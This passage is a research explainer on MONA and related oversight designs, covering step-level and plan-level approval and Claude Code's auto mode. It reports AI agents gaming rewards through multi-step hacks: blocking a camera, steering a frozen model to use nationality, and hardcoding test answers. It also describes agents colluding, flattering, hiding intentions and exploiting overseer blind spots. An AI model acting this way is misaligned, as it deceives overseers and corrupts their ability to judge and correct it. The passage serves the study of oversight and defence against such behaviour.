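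The contrast between MONA and ordinary training also appeared when the researchers trained a neural network for this task. In another test, they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from trying the hack.

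Farquhar and colleagues designed these three environments to elicit multi-step hacking, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. They built one more, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could earn more by colluding. Under ordinary training the agents often tried to collude but never converged on collusion, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### Approval that depends on what happens next

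An overseer could try to make approval more accurate by checking where an action leads. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, finish each episode by making the decision. They then used the reward from that decision as the approval for the summary.

Hacking returned even in this setup, which seems safe because the agent in training can't coordinate with its later self. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, though nobody had trained that model to do so.

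The causal diagram shows why. Approval now depends on the decision that follows the summary, so arrows run from the agent's action through that decision to the approval the agent maximizes. The theorem no longer rules out an incentive to control the decision. Approval has to depend on whether the action seems good to the overseer beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

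| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans whose point the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to score well and not mention that it is a hack |
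| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent may lead the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the rewards | This is the same as ordinary training |

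They expect the second way to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. The frozen model resembles the fourth way, except that the model replaces the overseer.

### When the overseer is itself a trained model

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that already did the task correctly. No real overseer would have such a policy. Heath (2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

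| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Farquhar's team released, so they aren't an independent replication of the experiment. The third row comes from a new run, in which about 88% of the time the agent neither hacked nor did the task as intended.

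That run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. If each attempt used all 50 moves, the agent had only about 30 attempts to learn from. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the 0% may reflect too little training rather than successful oversight. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit errors in the classifiers. Heath also ran most configurations only once.

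Even a successful version would lack part of MONA's appeal. The second classifier must be trained on examples of the hack, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like, while MONA is most useful when nobody knows.

### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that at first looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, experts understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated it beforehand would probably have given it a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty finding it.

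Go has an exact rule for who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is unreliable, a strange plan with a high score might be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both discoveries and hacks of this kind, so it will usually earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. That is a loss whenever the measurement is sound.

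The agent can still become better than the overseer at the task. If the overseer accurately forecasts how well things would go if some expert took over after each action, following those forecasts gives a policy at least as good as the expert's, for the same reason that one round of accurate ratings can't make a policy worse. An agent may also work faster than the overseer, or find a plan that the overseer would never have devised but can recognize as good.

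In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious damage. That advice now looks less secure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes agents that call tools without using the results, and warns that advanced agents may hide their intentions in very long chains of reasoning.

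### Hacks that MONA does not prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that looked up each expected test input and returned the matching answer. The penalty for long code outweighed the reward for doing this, but MONA itself did not discourage it. MONA also would not stop a chatbot from flattering its user.

Farquhar and colleagues think this still leaves the overseer with an easier problem, because a single step offers fewer ways to deceive and usually has less effect on the world. Whether it is easier depends on how well the overseer can judge steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained to score reasoning steps may reward steps that merely look plausible, so the agent learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Letting the agent explain its action could help the overseer understand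 a good plan, but it also gives the agent a chance to argue for a bad one.

A commenter on the blog post worried that an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impressed its judge but accomplished nothing. One of the researchers replied that many such mistakes would correct themselves. If the overseer carelessly approves of clicking the wrong link on a restaurant's website, the next approved step will be to go back, and the overseer is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. This works for errors that the overseer can see afterward and the agent can undo, but it would not help with a step that permanently misled the overseer.

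A multi-step hack could also get through if each step happened to look best to the overseer, although MONA does not search for such sequences. Looking a little further ahead can make the outcome worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that considers only the next reward happens to take the path with the highest total, 91, while an agent that considers the next two rewards ends up with −91.

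Finally, the theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained model may pursue something else. It might have its own goals and choose an action now because that action commits its later behaviour to those goals. MONA's training does not reward this, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it a reasonable concern, because the kind of agent that does well in training might also plan ahead in this way.

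## Combining approval of steps with approval of plans

MONA already mixes the two kinds of approval, because the agent optimizes one step at a time while the overseer rates each step by where it seems likely to lead. Designers can also change how much counts as a step, have the overseer review many past steps at once, or ask for approval of a plan before the agent starts.

### How large a step should be

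In MONA, a step ends when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. One turn of a conversation or one request to a website is a step. Designers can bundle several actions into one step or split them up. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself.

Large steps let the overseer judge how actions fit together. Suppose an overseer who misses losses under 1 reviews the self-torturer's dial in blocks of ten settings. Moving from 120 to 130 loses about 1.05, so the overseer stops the agent at 120, close to the best setting, instead of letting it run to 1,000. Larger steps also help when two choices have to match. If the agent makes both choices in one step, the overseer compares choosing A twice with choosing B twice, and picks A for both.

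But a larger step can bring back the hacks that MONA prevents. If writing tests and then writing the program count as one step, for example, writing trivial tests becomes a single-step hack, and the overseer has to notice that the tests are trivial.

In the discussion of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the researchers recommended fairly large steps for an agent that uses a computer. A step could contain perhaps a hundred actions if each is about as small as clicking a button. The researcher would also let the overseer see the immediate result of an action before rating it, to avoid simple mistakes. Another commenter suggested that raters should prefer several steps they can follow to one leap they can't, even if the leap is correct.

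A safe step might be quite long for a weak agent, but it may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short. The overseer may then have to approve steps so short that the overseer can't tell what they will lead to.

A designer can also keep the steps small but let the agent count the rewards of the next few, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. At step i, an agent that looks m steps ahead maximizes the expected value of

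r(cᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(cᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵐ r(cᵢ₊ₘ, aᵢ₊ₘ) + approval(cᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, aᵢ₊ₘ₊₁)

Under M-step myopia, rewards past the horizon don't count directly, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything after that point. Lowering the discount factor γ would also make the agent more short-sighted, but only gradually. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so a big enough reward could still make a hack worthwhile.

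Rewards beyond an agent's horizon can still affect its behavior indirectly. An agent that looks one step ahead from step 1 considers what it will do at step 2, which the reward at step 3 has shaped. Farquhar and colleagues think the result is hard to predict but probably more benign than that of ordinary training. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and more likely to hack, as in the camera experiment.

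### Comparing the present with the past

Even if the steps stay small, the overseer can catch a slow decline by comparing the present state with an earlier one. With the values used before, v(n) = 20√n − n, setting 100 is worth 100 and setting 200 is worth about 83. An overseer who misses losses under 1 will notice a loss of 17, even though no single step in between loses more than 0.3.

The result depends on which earlier state the overseer picks. Suppose the overseer makes the comparison at every setting, and the agent stops as soon as the overseer notices a loss.

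| What the overseer compares the present with | Setting at which the agent stops | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| The previous setting | 1,000 (no objection) | −368 |
| 3 settings back | 227 | 74.3 |
| 10 settings back | 129 | 98.2 |
| 100 settings back | 159 | 93.2 |
| The start | 402 | −1.0 |
| The best setting so far | 121 | 99.0 |

An overseer who looks back only 3 settings objects too late, because the losses have to become fairly steep before three of them add up to 1. Looking back 100 settings also delays the objection too long, because the gains on the way up to the peak offset the first losses after it. Comparing with the start is worse still, because the overseer doesn't object until the wearer has lost all the gains.

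The best state so far is the safest reference point, but the overseer has to identify that state and keep a reliable record of it. For software, a saved copy is enough. Pain is harder to record, so the wearer would have to remember how setting 100 felt or go back and try it. The overseer needs only one record if they replace it only when the present state is noticeably better, and the agent then stops within about 2 of the peak value. But if the overseer replaces the record whenever the present state doesn't look worse, the record is updated at every step and the overseer never objects.

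Looking back also protects some overseers with circular preferences. Alex started with computer C and would trade it for B. If he compares every offer with what he had at the start, he then refuses to trade B for A, because he prefers C to A. He ends up with B and $99, as he would have by reasoning backward.

This method can't detect risks that turned out well. After 500 actions that each had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, everything may look as it did at the start. The overseer would have to track the cumulative risk, and a 5% limit on it would stop the agent after 51 actions. It is less clear that the overseer should want such a limit, because action 52 is no more dangerous than action 1, and refusing it on account of past risks violates separability.

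A running total also shows a loss only after it has happened. That is enough if the agent can restore a saved copy, but it would not help Eve once she had eaten piece 500,001 of the apple.

During training, an overseer can use these comparisons to decide whether the next step is a good idea without undoing MONA's protection. But if the overseer lowers the ratings of the last hundred steps because the total has fallen, those ratings depend on what the steps led to. The agent then has an incentive to make the present state look better or the earlier state look worse.

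### Choosing one response for everyone who might ask

A running total tracks one series of steps, but a chatbot has a huge number of separate conversations. The overseer may object to a pattern across them that isn't visible in any single one.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The January 2026 text, *Claude's Constitution*, observes that because so many people send messages to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask what the best response to all of them would be.

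Suppose 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use its help to cause harm. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the help would let them do very little damage.

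This exercise shouldn't change the answer for an overseer who only adds up expected benefits and harms. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 senders gain 1 each and the other does 500 worth of harm. Answering is worth 499 in total and 0.499 per message on average, so it is right either way. The exercise is still useful because someone who reads a single polite message may treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse as zero.

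As with Omega's box, an agent has to consider its whole policy when that policy changes the situation it will face, for example by affecting who asks. Anthropic discusses a user who claims to be a nurse and wants information about medication that could harm somebody at risk. *Open problems with Claude’s constitution* objects that people will discover which claims work and tell others. If the share of harmful senders then rises from 1 to 10 in 1,000, answering is worth 990 − 10 × 500 = −4,010. The post therefore recommends a decision procedure that works even if users largely know what it is.

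Anthropic says thinking in terms of policies can also help Claude when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This should work best within one conversation, where Claude can see the earlier pieces. If the pieces arrive in separate conversations, most people who send any one of them may have good reasons, and refusing would be unfair to them. Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations, which is one reason it wants Claude to follow its more specific guidelines.

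The constitution also covers the risk that a model talking with so many people will make their views more alike. In principle, a model that chose a policy could compare time to a river in half its answers and to a weaver in the other half, without knowing what it had told anybody else. A trained model might not do this, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

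OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision removes much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

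Anthropic also relies on judgment. It replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of its reasons, so that its models could handle new situations. The new subsection of the Model Spec is about understanding the particular person from the context, while Anthropic's exercise is about everyone who could have sent the same message. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, because more context narrows the group. If a long chat history is full of details about hospital work, few of the people who could plausibly have written it are only pretending to be nurses.

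Both companies approve a way of choosing responses and have to test the model to find out what policy results. They don't have to review every context in advance, but the model has to infer which policy its overseer would endorse.

### Approving a plan first

An overseer can approve a plan for one task more easily than a policy for every conversation. The agent proposes a plan, the overseer accepts or changes it, and the agent carries it out, asking for approval again if it has to depart from the plan. This lets the overseer judge how the steps fit together before the agent takes any of them. For example, nobody would approve a plan for Abraham to set out for the mountain and then turn back.

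A plan is a short description of a long series of actions, so the overseer may misunderstand it. "Tidy up the old files" could include deleting a folder the overseer still needs. The agent also has to decide what counts as a departure from the plan, and if its training rewarded finished tasks, it may have learned to interpret the plan generously. The overseer can limit this discretion by listing events that always require new approval, such as going over a set budget or deleting anything that has no copy. Plan approval doesn't prevent a hack that the overseer fails to recognize in the plan.

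Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, uses both kinds of approval. Users can accept or reject its plans. Originally, it also asked by default before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes. They could avoid the prompts by using a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do, or by turning off all permission checks.

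Users approve nearly all of these prompts. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in March 2026, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026), and at 97% in August, in its own *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But users reject 39% of plans, according to a post on the software site Hyrax. The post infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the prompts by reflex.

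The difference between 3% and 39% doesn't by itself show that users pay more attention to plans than to individual steps. As Anthropic notes, most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A plan also covers many actions, any of which might be objectionable. If each plan had 16 steps and users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans even if they paid equal attention to plans and steps.

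A test with dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention. Hyrax reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), and that their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A tired user who approves an action after 50 prompts isn't really endorsing it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline over a session.

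In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode the model makes the permission decisions itself, and safeguards check each action before it runs. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The teams that adopted it may already have differed from the others, though. The classifier still missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the test. A classifier or an attentive person judging each command alone could also approve a series of harmless commands that is harmful as a whole.

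Some users choose the kind of approval based on who would be affected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to checking each review himself.

### When the overseer approves a plan but rejects one of its steps

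Suppose an overseer approves a plan and later objects to one of its steps. The agent can stop, or it can carry on because the overseer approved the whole plan.

The Wednesday judgment is often based on better information. The overseer may have learned a new fact, or may only now see what a line in the plan meant. Mistakes are also usually easier to correct if the agent stops. An agent that stops unnecessarily can resume on Thursday, but if it wrongly deletes a file, the file may be lost permanently. An agent that always put the plan first would also keep acting on any error in it, much like Christiano's agent with a mistaken goal.

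The Monday judgment may be better if the overseer is giving in to temptation, like the impatient overseer who wanted his 50 on day 10, or if the steps work only when taken together. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new system in two halves. Moving everything is worth 10, moving nothing is worth 6, and leaving the records split between two systems is worth 0. After the first half, the overseer considers the second half on its own, thinks it looks risky and rejects it. The company ends up with 0, when it would have had 6 if the agent had never started.

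Three questions to the overseer can help tell these cases apart.

1. Would you have approved the plan on Monday if you had known what you know now? If not, the agent should stop, because the approval rested on missing information.
2. Do you still object after seeing what will happen to the rest of the plan without this step? If not, the objection came from assuming the wrong continuation, and the agent can carry on with the overseer's present agreement.
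3. Would you object to the same step if it were two weeks away? If so, the overseer has probably had a lasting change of mind, and the agent should stop. If not, the objection is probably a temptation.

The impatient overseer would still have approved the plan, knows that waiting brings 100, and objects only when the 50 is close. His objection therefore comes from temptation, and the plan should take precedence over it.

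Even then, an agent should carry on only if the overseer agreed beforehand that the plan would be binding. Otherwise, the agent could dismiss any objection by calling it a temptation. Someone other than the agent should also write the questions, because their wording can influence the answers.

The questions give the wrong result for the overseer in the Allais problem, who ranks the gamble higher as a plan but prefers the sure million once a white ball comes up. He would also prefer the sure million two weeks ahead, so the third question makes his objection look like a lasting change of mind, although his ranking of the plans never changed. To respect that ranking, the agent would have to agree on the choice with him before the draw.
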